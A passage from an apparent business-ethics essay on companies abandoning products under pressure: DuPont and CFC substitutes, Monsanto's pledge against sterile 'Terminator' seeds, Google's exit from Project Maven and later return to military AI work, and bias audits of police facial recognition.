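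Household refrigerators could also be cooled with hydrocarbons. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten trial models that used them. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. American health and safety rules kept them out of the United States, where appliance makers had already settled on HFC-134a. Hydrocarbons were of little use to DuPont, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing other substitutes. It could afford to stop making CFCs because it had a substitute to sell, though not necessarily the least harmful one.

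Governments later amended the Montreal Protocol to control CFC substitutes with a high warming effect, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University programme. About twenty years after its decision on CFCs, DuPont publicly supported phasing out HFCs too.

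## Monsanto's pledge not to sell sterile seeds

Eleven years after DuPont gave up a product that had factories and customers, Monsanto gave up one that nobody had yet made work. Monsanto had no sales to lose, but it may have lost the chance to build a large business, since sterile seed could have made farmers buy again every year. The cost of the pledge depends on how much more Monsanto would have earned from sterile seed than from the methods it already had for stopping farmers from replanting.

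### How the sterility system works

A farmer who buys soybean seed once can keep part of the harvest and sow it the next year without paying again. *Control of plant gene expression* (Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues, 1998), a US patent, described a way to prevent this. The US patent office granted it on 3 March 1998 to its joint owners, the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a Mississippi cotton seed company.

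The system adds three stretches of DNA to a plant:

- The first contains a lethal gene and a promoter, the piece of DNA that switches a gene on. This promoter becomes active only in the last stages of a seed's development. A blocking sequence sits between the two and keeps the promoter from working on the gene.
- The second contains the gene for a recombinase, an enzyme that recognizes the markers at each end of the blocking sequence and cuts it out.
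- The third contains the gene for a repressor, which keeps the recombinase gene switched off.

The seed company and the farmer then go through these steps:

1. The company multiplies its seed for as many generations as it needs. The repressor is working, the block stays in place and the seed is fertile.
2. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that disables the repressor. In the version for cotton, the antibiotic tetracycline can do this.
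3. The seed starts making recombinase, which removes the block and joins the promoter to the lethal gene.
4. The farmer sows the seed. The crop grows normally, since the promoter is still inactive.
5. As the crop's own seeds mature, the promoter switches on the lethal gene, and those seeds can never germinate.

The harvest is otherwise unchanged, so the farmer can still sell it for food, feed or fibre. A second version needs no chemical, because one parent plant carries the blocked lethal gene, the other carries the recombinase, and crossing them puts both in the offspring.

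Oliver and colleagues listed several uses for the invention, such as preventing a crop from accidentally reseeding itself or escaping from the field. Campaigners thought it had a more obvious commercial purpose, and ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998) described it as a technology for stopping unauthorized seed saving. The scientific review *Transgene Bioconfinement* gives much the same account of the technology's origins.

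### The campaign and the letter

Monsanto became the main target in May 1998, when it bid for Delta and Pine Land, although it had not invented the sterile-seed system. Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won't Commercialize Terminator* called the result a public relations disaster. According to the history *Breeding confusion*, activists had named the technology "Terminator" and explained it by comparing it to hybrid corn, which farmers also have to buy each year.

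Farmers, environmental groups and development agencies protested for nearly two years, mainly out of concern for poor farmers. Halweil's *Monsanto drops the terminator* cites an estimate that 80 percent of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America depended on saved seed. Nobody would have had to buy the sterile kind, and Bayer's *Here are the facts about Agriculture and Nutrition* (2020) makes this argument about patented seed in general, pointing out that farmers can change seed whenever they choose. The argument is weaker for farmers who plant grain from a local market without knowing where it came from, because they would discover that it came from a sterile crop only when nothing grew.

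India banned the technology in 1998, according to *Farmer-suicide in India*. The following year, the agriculture committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization said the technology needed careful attention, according to a Convention on Biological Diversity document. The US government was unlikely to ban it, since one of its departments owned half the patent.

Monsanto retreated in two stages. In April 1999 it called for an independent review of all "gene protection systems", its term for genetic methods of protecting a seed company's investment, and promised not to sell any until the review was over. In June Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, advised Monsanto's directors to support labels on genetically modified food and to disavow sterile seed. Vidal (1999) reported in the Guardian that they met in secret at a hotel near the White House. Conway was a difficult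 critic to dismiss because he had spent much of his career working with peasant farmers and his foundation financed crop biotechnology for poor countries.

On 4 October Shapiro wrote to Conway that Monsanto was publicly committing "not to commercialize sterile seed technologies". The independent review had not finished, and no new evidence of harm had appeared. DuPont could cite the Ozone Trends Panel when it changed its position, but Monsanto was responding to opposition. Shapiro largely acknowledged this when he credited the decision to advice from Conway, other experts and the company's own "very important grower constituency".

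Shapiro's pledge was narrower than the headlines suggested, because it ruled out commercializing the technology but not studying it or owning patents on it. He set no penalty for breaking the pledge and named nobody to check compliance. He also made an exception for switching off engineered traits, and Monsanto already held patents on ways to do this. Farmers could replant seed of this kind, but the new crop would lack the insect resistance or other trait that Monsanto had charged for. This would protect much of the same revenue as sterility, probably with less public anger.

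Shapiro wrote that Monsanto was not spending money on trait switching at the time, but this did not reassure campaigners. ETC Group complained in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) that work on what it called "Traitor Technologies" would continue. Cory Ollikka, president of Canada's National Farmers Union, called the pledge "welcome news in a very small sort of way", according to The Western Producer's *Halt on terminator gene gets critics re-evaluating* (1999).

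### What already kept farmers from replanting

Sterile seed would have added nothing where farmers already bought new seed every year. Most American and European farmers did so when Monsanto entered the seed business, according to WGBH's *Top five myths of genetically modified seeds busted* (2012). Corn growers had relied on commercial hybrids for more than half a century. A hybrid is a cross between two parent lines, and its offspring are a mixture of inferior plants, so replanting its seed isn't worthwhile. Breeders also sell hybrid canola and sugar beet.

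Soybeans and cotton were different because farmers mostly grew varieties that they could reproduce from saved seed. For these crops, Monsanto relied on the law. American growers who bought its engineered seed signed an agreement to plant it for just one season. Even without such an agreement, US law restricts trade in protected varieties. For example, a grower may sell stored grain to a dairy as feed but may not sell it in unmarked bags for planting. University of Maryland Extension (2022) warns that courts have rarely tolerated attempts to get around this rule.

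Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, found a way around his contract with Monsanto by buying ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that normally sells them for food and feed. Many of the beans carried Monsanto's gene for surviving the weedkiller glyphosate. Bowman planted them, sprayed the field, saved seed from the plants that survived and repeated this for several seasons. He argued that Monsanto's patent rights had ended once someone first sold the beans. In Bowman v. Monsanto (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a farmer who buys a patented seed may use or resell it, but may not copy it by growing more. Bowman owed Monsanto about $84,000.

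The case is good evidence that patents could serve much of the same purpose as sterile seed in the United States, though Shapiro could not have known the outcome 14 years earlier. The licensing revenue of Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, is also evidence. Bayer's *Genetically Modified Crops* (2023) puts the licensing revenue of its crop business, which sold no sterile seeds, at more than 2 billion euros, most of it from seeds and traits.

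But suing farmers is slow and makes enemies, and patents need a government willing to enforce them. Sterility would have worked everywhere, and it would have added the most protection in countries with weak patent laws or none. But *Farmer-suicide in India* and the UN's concern suggest that these countries were also the most likely to ban it. Other farmers saved seed because they could not afford to buy any, so making their saved seed useless would not have turned them into customers.

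### What the pledge cost

The highest estimate of what Monsanto stood to gain from sterile seeds came from protesters, who claimed in a 1999 letter to the US agriculture secretary that the company could make as much as $1.5 billion a year. They attributed the figure to Delta and Pine Land. Vidal describes Monsanto as a $12 billion a year corporation, so that gain would have equalled an eighth of its revenue. If managers had believed the figure, they would not have considered sterile seed a peripheral product, even though it had no sales.

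There were good reasons to discount it heavily. Shapiro estimated that any sale was at least five years away. Bayer now says that an engineered trait takes about 16.5 years and $115 million to get from concept to market. For the system to work on a commercial scale, the chemical treatment also had to reach nearly every seed. In February 2006, more than six years after the pledge, Monsanto's British office still said that the technology did not exist.

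A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose half of the $1.5 billion would have been profit and full sales were ten years away. At ten times yearly profit, the business would then be worth $7.5 billion, or about $2.9 billion in 1999 at a 10 percent discount rate. With a one-in-five chance that the system would work, remain legal and find buyers, the growth option was worth about $580 million. If the protesters' figure was ten times too high, which is easy to believe, the option was worth about $58 million.

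The profit margin and the odds are guesses. Still, the larger result is less than a third of the $1.8 billion that Monsanto was offering for Delta and Pine Land, including its cotton seed business. Added exit costs were close to zero. Patents, contracts and hybrids also reduced the loss, by lowering V in the cost formula. V should include only the extra income from sterility, but the protesters' figure may also include income that those three already protected.

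But Monsanto also had an existing biotechnology business to protect. Europeans were resisting genetically modified food, and sterile seed gave opponents an easily understood example. The Western Producer reported that analysts thought the company was wise to back away for this reason. Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999) reported a more specific fear, that American farmers would abandon modified seed altogether. On the higher estimate of the option's value, the pledge would have paid for itself if it protected $58 million a year in profit, equal to about 0.5 percent of Monsanto's sales.

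A purely commercial motive is therefore enough to explain the decision, though Conway's arguments may also have influenced Shapiro. In Baron's terms, the company was probably yielding to a threat. It is less clear whether the pledge helped the company. European resistance continued, and much of the European Union still does not allow farmers to grow genetically modified crops. Many people also continued to believe that Monsanto sold sterile seed. Genetic Literacy Project's *Dissecting claims about Monsanto suing farmers for accidentally planting patented seeds* (2024) was still correcting this belief 25 years later. The pledge may have prevented a worse outcome, but nobody can measure that.

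Monsanto had little reason to fear losing the business to a rival, because DuPont and Novartis also promised not to use the technology, and Pesticide Action Network reported a similar pledge from AstraZeneca. The exception was Delta and Pine Land, which had made no such promise.

### The pledge after 1999

In December 1999, two months after Shapiro's letter, Monsanto withdrew its bid for Delta and Pine Land after antitrust objections. Delta and Pine Land and the Department of Agriculture kept the patent. *Terminator Terminated?*, by Fedco Seeds, a seed seller opposed to the technology, concluded that Monsanto's disclaimer meant nothing because the company had given up something it didn't own. That is too harsh, since Monsanto was large enough to have licensed the system or developed its own. But for the next seven years the pledge did not bind Delta and Pine Land, the company most likely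 to bring sterile seed to market.

In 2000 the countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended against field tests and commercial use of sterile-seed technology until there was enough research on the risks. The recommendation was not binding, and the United States has never ratified the treaty. India and Brazil passed laws against the technology.

The industry remained interested in these genetic controls. In 2003 the International Seed Federation, a trade body, published a paper in favor of them. ETC Group (2003) treated the paper as a sign that Monsanto was reversing its position, and warned that a reversal could wipe out investors' confidence in biotechnology. Roger Krueger, a Monsanto employee, co-wrote the paper, according to the Ban Terminator Campaign. Monsanto later said he had argued for studying such controls case by case and had not promoted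 sterile seed in particular.

Monsanto's 2005 *Pledge Report* described its commitment as covering sterile seed "in food crops", a limit that Shapiro had not made. *Biotech giant Monsanto revises pledge on suicide seeds* (2006) quotes a further passage in which the company "does not rule out" one of these technologies in future. The limit mattered because it would have exempted cotton, which is not mainly a food crop and was the crop most likely to get sterile seed first. Cotton was Delta and Pine Land's main business, and the patent sets out a version of the system specifically for it.

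Campaigners publicized the change on 20 February 2006, in ETC Group's *Monsanto May Commercialize Terminator* (2006). In an email two days later, collected by ETC Group (2006), Monsanto's British office repeated the words "in food crops", insisted that nothing had changed and dismissed the critics' suspicions as "bunkum and balderdash". As evidence, it quoted Shapiro's remark that Monsanto did not rule out future development of "these technologies". But Shapiro's 1999 letter made that exception for methods that leave seed fertile, and the office applied it to sterile seeds, which the letter had ruled out.

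Two days later the same office told the campaign that the commitment applied to all the company's crops. On 27 February Monsanto's director of public policy, Diane Herndon, apologized for the confusion and wrote that the company stood by its commitment not to use genetic engineering that results in sterile seeds. "Period," she added. She said the report was only meant to distinguish sterile seed from trait switching, which the company was still studying. ETC Group did not believe the wording was a mistake and said Krueger had described the policy the same way in January.

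Either explanation is possible. A careless editor could have added the phrase, but it is odd that the British office defended it before withdrawing it. The correction took a week and happened because outsiders had compared the new text with the old one. It may not have lasted, because Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?* reproduces a Monsanto statement that again limits the 1999 commitment to food crops.

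In March 2006 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Curitiba, Brazil, and reaffirmed their recommendation in stronger language. Monsanto acquired Delta and Pine Land's rights in the patent when it completed its purchase of the company in 2007. For the first time, the pledge covered a technology that Monsanto controlled. The patent has since expired, and as of 2025 neither Monsanto nor any other company had sold sterile seed anywhere.

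The pledge was only one reason sterile seeds stayed off the market. By 2007 two of the largest farming countries had outlawed the technology, most governments had advised against testing it, and any company that tried to sell it could expect a repeat of the 1999 protests. The pledge made it harder for Monsanto in particular to return to the technology, because campaigners could quote its written promise.

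Bayer has not sold sterile seed since it bought Monsanto. In its brochure on agriculture, it defends seed patents and the fees that farmers owe when they resow protected seed, but does not mention the pledge. In 2023 it made a different commitment that addresses Conway's objection more directly. Bayer wrote that it does not intend to enforce its patents against smallholders who save seed for private, noncommercial use to escape extreme poverty. This costs Bayer little, for the same reason that sterile seed would have earned little from these farmers.

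The controversy also had a downside, though not for Monsanto. Critics of modified crops worry that engineered genes will spread to wild plants and neighboring fields, and sterility can prevent this. *Transgene Bioconfinement* describes sterility as particularly promising for plants grown from cuttings or other plant parts, such as poplar and some kinds of hemp, because their growers don't need fertile seed. But *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* suggests that past public controversy, along with uncertainty about how regulators would treat such systems, may have made companies reluctant to try them.

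## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The campaign against Monsanto came mostly from outside the company, but Google's own employees led the one against Project Maven. In 2018 they got Google to leave a small Pentagon contract that its sales team expected to grow. In 2026 employees protested a deal to put Google's AI on classified military networks, and Google signed it anyway. Defence work was a tiny part of Google's revenue both times, so the size of the business can't explain why the company gave in to staff only the first time.

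### What Google supplied

American drones were recording more video than military analysts could watch, so the Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have software analyze some of it. eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* reports, from the Pentagon's memo, that the project was meant to reduce human involvement in video analysis and produce more usable intelligence for the campaign against the Islamic State.

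Maven used computer vision, in which a neural network learns from a large set of images labeled by people to recognize and mark similar objects in new footage. Maven's first goal was to detect up to 38 categories of object, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes*, and it could also follow individuals as they came and went. The Intercept (2018) reported that the footage came from a fleet of 1,100 drones and that the military wanted to better target bombing strikes.

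Google described its role as modest. Bloomberg's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* reported that the company said it was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its machine learning toolkit, to a pilot project that used unclassified data. Engadget's *Google is helping US military train AI to study drone footage* reported that Google also said the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only."

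TensorFlow was already free to download, so the Pentagon was presumably paying for something more. An internal timeline published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes Google engineers working with the military to continually improve the product, including its user interface. In October 2017, a team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would start testing it the following June. Google was also considering how to handle tasks harder than detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

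### From secret contract to public withdrawal

Google won the work in September 2017 after what Aileen Black, a member of its defence sales team, called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights." The contract ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and barred press releases without both sides' consent. Black warned colleagues that Google's role would get out eventually. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, thought it would be "red meat to the media." Managers therefore knew about the reputational risk when they took the contract. In the published emails they worried about journalists but gave little sign of expecting a staff revolt.

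Gizmodo disclosed the project on 6 March 2018, and a Google spokesperson confirmed it to Vanian (2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). By April, more than 4,000 employees had signed a petition asking Google to cancel the project and promise never again to "build warfare technology" (AI News, 2018). They made up roughly one in twenty of the about 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. More than 700 academics wrote in support, and about a dozen employees resigned.

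Greene announced on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract. She said Google would not choose Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She also said Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

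Google completed the contract rather than cancelling it. Greene wrote on Google's blog that the cloud division "honors its contracts." The Air Force analysts were due to begin testing the software the same month she announced the exit.

Six days after that announcement, Google published seven principles for its AI work and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms," technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights. In the same post, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

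These principles may not have forbidden Maven. Google had maintained that the project was non-offensive, and software that finds trucks in video has uses other than choosing targets. Like DuPont with its 1975 promise on CFCs, Google kept the right to interpret its own words. Its commitment not to seek more Maven work was narrower but firmer.

### How much business was at stake

Greene told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black wrote in an email that it was worth $15 million to Google over 18 months, out of a total deal of $25 million to $30 million. She expected spending to be "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew.

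The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's revenue, and most later accounts have repeated that reading. But Black may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. If Google had kept the same 50 to 60 percent share as in the first deal, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year.

Black also said Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI (the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), which was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless" because a cloud company needs certification to handle sensitive government data.

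Alphabet's revenue in 2018 was about $136.8 billion, most of it from advertising, and its cloud division brought in about $5.8 billion. The table compares each estimate with both figures.

| What was at stake | Revenue per year | Share of Alphabet's revenue | Share of cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, as Greene described it ($9 million) | $6 million | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Contract, as Black described it ($15 million) | $10 million | 0.007% | 0.2% |
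| Growth foreseen in the email | $250 million | 0.18% | 4.3% |
| JEDI, if Google had won all of it | $1 billion | 0.73% | 17% |

The contract was worth less than an hour of Alphabet's revenue, and even the $250 million a year would have been less than a day's. But JEDI could have been a major source of revenue for the cloud division, so it may have mattered a great deal to the executive who ran the division, even if it was peripheral to Alphabet.

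Maven was peripheral to Alphabet as a whole even when expected growth is counted. Suppose Google could have earned a 20 percent profit margin on defence work, which is generous for a cloud business that was losing money. Valued at ten times yearly profit, $250 million of annual Maven revenue would be worth $500 million, and a one-in-five chance of winning JEDI would add about $400 million. The total is just over 0.1 percent of Alphabet's market value of nearly $800 billion.

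### The separate decision on JEDI

Google was still interested in JEDI after it gave up Maven, but it withdrew from the bidding in October 2018, days before bids were due. It said it couldn't be sure the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not yet hold. It added that it would have bid for some portions if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier.

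Google probably gave up much less than the contract's headline value, because a bidder without the necessary certifications had little chance against Amazon, which already ran a cloud service for the CIA. But the two reasons may be related. Earlier in 2018, nine of Google's cloud engineers had refused to build an "air gap," a security feature that physically separates a customer's data from everyone else's and that Google needed for sensitive military work. Staff resistance may therefore have contributed to both the certification problem and the principles.

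Nobody earned much from JEDI. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. Its replacement went to four companies, including Google.

### Staff power or a small contract?

Google's employees could hurt the company by leaving, much as Baron's petrol buyers could hurt Shell by driving to another station. People who could build machine learning systems were scarce, and competitors were eager to hire them. Specialists with only a few years' experience could earn $300,000 or more a year in salary and stock. A researcher who left had skills that Google had trouble replacing and might take them to a rival. Staff could also refuse an assignment, as the nine cloud engineers did, and managers could hardly dismiss them without losing the people the project needed.

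A rough calculation shows how few resignations would have wiped out Google's profit from Maven. Suppose each resignation cost Google $300,000 in recruitment and delayed work, and that renewing the contract on its original terms would have earned a 20 percent profit, or $3 million. Ten more resignations would have cancelled that profit, and Google had already seen more than ten. If Maven had grown to $250 million a year, the profit would have been $50 million, and cancelling it would have taken about 167 resignations a year, or around 4 percent of the people who signed the petition. The cost per resignation and the profit margin are both guesses, but unless they are badly wrong, the petition still looks expensive for Google.

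Staff pressure explains Google's decision to leave better than the small size of the contract, which was just as small when Google signed it. Between September 2017 and June 2018, the known business prospects if anything improved, since the Pentagon added $100 million to Maven's budget a month after the disclosure. But the reaction got worse, and Greene gave that as her reason. The contract's small size does explain why a petition and a dozen resignations were enough to make Google leave.

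Bad publicity is harder to separate from staff pressure, because employees generated much of it. The academics' letter and the press coverage would have embarrassed Google even if its staff had been content. But there was no sign that consumers were abandoning Google's search engine over Project Maven. The Intercept (2019) called the decision a major concession to workers, which seems right.

### The Pentagon's objections and Maven's growth

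In the Pentagon's first public response, a spokeswoman said that it valued all its relationships with companies involved in Maven, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, argued that the software might save American and civilian lives, and objected that Google was refusing the Pentagon while running an AI centre in China. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military.

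Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military and was working with the US Defense Department on cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare. This answered the charge of disloyalty, but not Work's argument about lives. People who think better image analysis makes strikes more accurate will see harm in Google's exit, apart from any lost revenue. The protesters thought better analysis would make strikes easier to order, and the software could plausibly do both.

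Google's exit didn't stop Maven. Amazon's cloud service already handled some of the project's computing in 2017, and Palantir, a data analysis company with long experience in intelligence work, took over much of Google's role. Maven grew from a drone video project into a system that combines data from many sensors to help commanders find and choose targets. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

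Spread over five years, the higher ceiling is about $255 million a year, almost exactly the figure in Black's email. The match is partly luck, because the ceiling is a maximum for one supplier and came years later than she expected. Still, her forecast was realistic, and the growth Google gave up went to a competitor. No equivalent of the Montreal Protocol restrained Google's rivals, and its halt probably affected the military mainly by causing some delay.

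### Google's return to military work

The AI Principles left Google free to sell ordinary cloud services to the military, and it soon did. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as the four companies eligible for up to $9 billion in total orders under the successor to its JEDI cloud contract.

In 2021 Google and Amazon also agreed to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal that drew the next protests. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. A buyer that had seen Google withdraw from Maven might well want such a clause, since it makes a later halt a breach of contract. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive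 or classified military workloads. In April 2024, the company fired about 50 people after employees held sit-ins against Nimbus.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson, asked about the change, pointed to a blog post that did not mention the pledges. In that post, *Responsible AI*, Google justified the revision in general terms, saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies and companies that shared their values should work together to support national security.

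The new text replaced a list of forbidden uses with case-by-case judgement. Google would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks." Employees could argue that a project broke the old list, but they would find it much harder to prove that managers had weighed benefits and risks wrongly.

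Military AI contracts followed quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its personnel, with Google's Gemini as the first model. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the platform, according to the Pentagon's release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In the same release, the Pentagon announced that Google and seven other companies would provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use."

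Under Google's deal with the Pentagon, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Experts told Nolan that this wording is not enforceable against the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they block something lawful the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a stronger assurance on surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text.

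### Why the 2026 protest failed

Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and later quit. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers had insisted beforehand that the company would not give in. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had also resigned over the contracts.

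The military market had grown. The Pentagon sought $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). Alphabet had also grown, to about $400 billion of revenue in 2025. A $200 million agreement is 0.05 percent of that revenue, a smaller share than Maven was once expected to reach. Officials did not disclose the value of the classified contracts, but even if Google won a twentieth of the $33.7 billion, it would add only about 0.4 percent to Alphabet's revenue.

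Military AI was therefore still a peripheral part of Google's business, and Google kept it. This doesn't refute the claim that Maven was easier to drop because it was peripheral, but it shows that a small share of revenue is a poor predictor of whether a company will give up the work.

A bigger change was that Google had more to lose by refusing. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it rejected similar terms, and Google could argue that refusing would create serious legal and business risks. This makes R negative in the cost formula, because a halt would lose goodwill with a government that can damage the rest of the business. Generals had criticized Google in 2018, but it had faced no comparable penalty. In 2026 Google could also argue that its refusal would deprive the military of little, because seven other companies had agreed to supply classified networks.

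Staff had also lost some of their power to refuse military work. Maven needed engineers to build and refine a product for the Pentagon, and they could decline. Gemini already existed and served ordinary customers. Work that improves it for consumers can also improve its military use, so employees can't easily withhold their labour from the latter without quitting. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people.

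Organizing had also become harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that after 2018 the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal. The 1,000 signers were roughly one in 190 of the about 190,000 people at Alphabet, compared with one in twenty for Maven.

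Google's employees kept signing petitions, though. In July 2026, union leaders delivered one with 4,500 names asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The two campaigns were organized differently and the comparison is loose, but employees who fear for their jobs are less able to threaten to quit.

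This applies less to the specialists at DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and worries about researchers leaving. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, resigned in October over the military contracts. She publicized a clause that barred staff for life from criticizing DeepMind, and the company is now looking to amend it. So employees could still win a concession, at least one that required almost no sacrifice from Google and did not offend any government.

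Union organizers at Google DeepMind now want a collective agreement that would let employees decline projects on ethical grounds, regardless of how many staff were angry at the time. About 300 of DeepMind's London staff had sought to join a union in spring 2025, partly because of the dropped pledges. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot on recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says that it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. According to Steinhorn, the company's legal position is that a union may negotiate over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts its members work on.

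## Facial recognition and the refusal of police customers

Google let one contract with one customer lapse, but in a single week of June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all pulled back from selling facial recognition to a whole class of customer, the police. Police work brought them so little money that the halts are weak evidence of what a company will sacrifice. They are more useful for showing how companies limit the scope of a halt, because each company chose wording that left part of the business open, and later contracts have raised questions about what that wording covers.

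### How face matching works and fails

Face recognition software first finds a face in a picture. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or faceprint. The network has been trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The software scores how similar the new list is to each one in a database and reports the pairs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

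Errors grow with the size of the database. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the first police agency known to have used Amazon's Rekognition software, was searching more than 300,000 jail photographs in 2019, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability f, and each comparison is independent, then a search of N photographs for someone who isn't among them turns up at least one stranger with probability

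1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate is one in a million comparisons, a search of 300,000 photographs has about a 26 percent chance of returning at least one false match. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 95 percent. A difference between groups that looks negligible when comparing two photographs can therefore matter a great deal in a police search.

The rates differ for a few reasons. A network trained on few pictures of dark-skinned women learns less about what distinguishes one woman's face from another's. Badly exposed photographs of dark skin also lose detail. If the operator then applies one threshold to everybody, the groups whose faces the network places close together get more false matches.

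Amazon told police to rely only on matches in which the system was 99 percent confident, but Washington County had in effect removed that threshold. Chris Adzima, who built the county's search page, had dropped the confidence scores and made the page return five faces every time, because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had made a mistake.

### What the audits measured

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested whether commercial software could tell if a face belonged to a man or a woman, a simpler task than matching faces. In two standard sets of test photographs, 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the faces were lighter-skinned, so good average scores could hide failures on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries,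 and graded the faces on a scale that dermatologists use for skin type.

"Gender Shades," a 2018 paper, tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified the gender of people in portraits. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on newer versions of the same products and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. The three original targets had cut their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's error rate was 8.66 percent overall and 31.37 percent for darker-skinned women, while Kairos's rates were 6.60 and 22.50 percent. Publicity had apparently pushed the companies named in the first audit to fix their software, while the two new ones lagged behind.

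Amazon disputed the findings. It had a fair point, since a program can misjudge gender and still match faces well. The *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, still describe facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as gender, as separate from face comparison. But in 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested face matching, and Rekognition wrongly paired 28 members of Congress with people in police mug shots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of color. The ACLU had used the software's default threshold of 80 percent, and Amazon objected that police should use a higher one. What Washington County was doing weakens that objection.

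Government tests have since measured face matching on a much larger scale. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for 189 algorithms. Many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, but the gap varied widely, and it was small for some of the most accurate algorithms. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on the face search tool used with the national police database. When the person was not in the database and the match threshold was low, the tool returned a false match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people.

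None of this made the product impossible to sell. Microsoft's algorithms ranked broadly first or second in the 2018 NIST tests, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. Better accuracy would not have satisfied the many campaigners who wanted a ban, because error-free software would be a more powerful surveillance tool.

### Four days in June 2020

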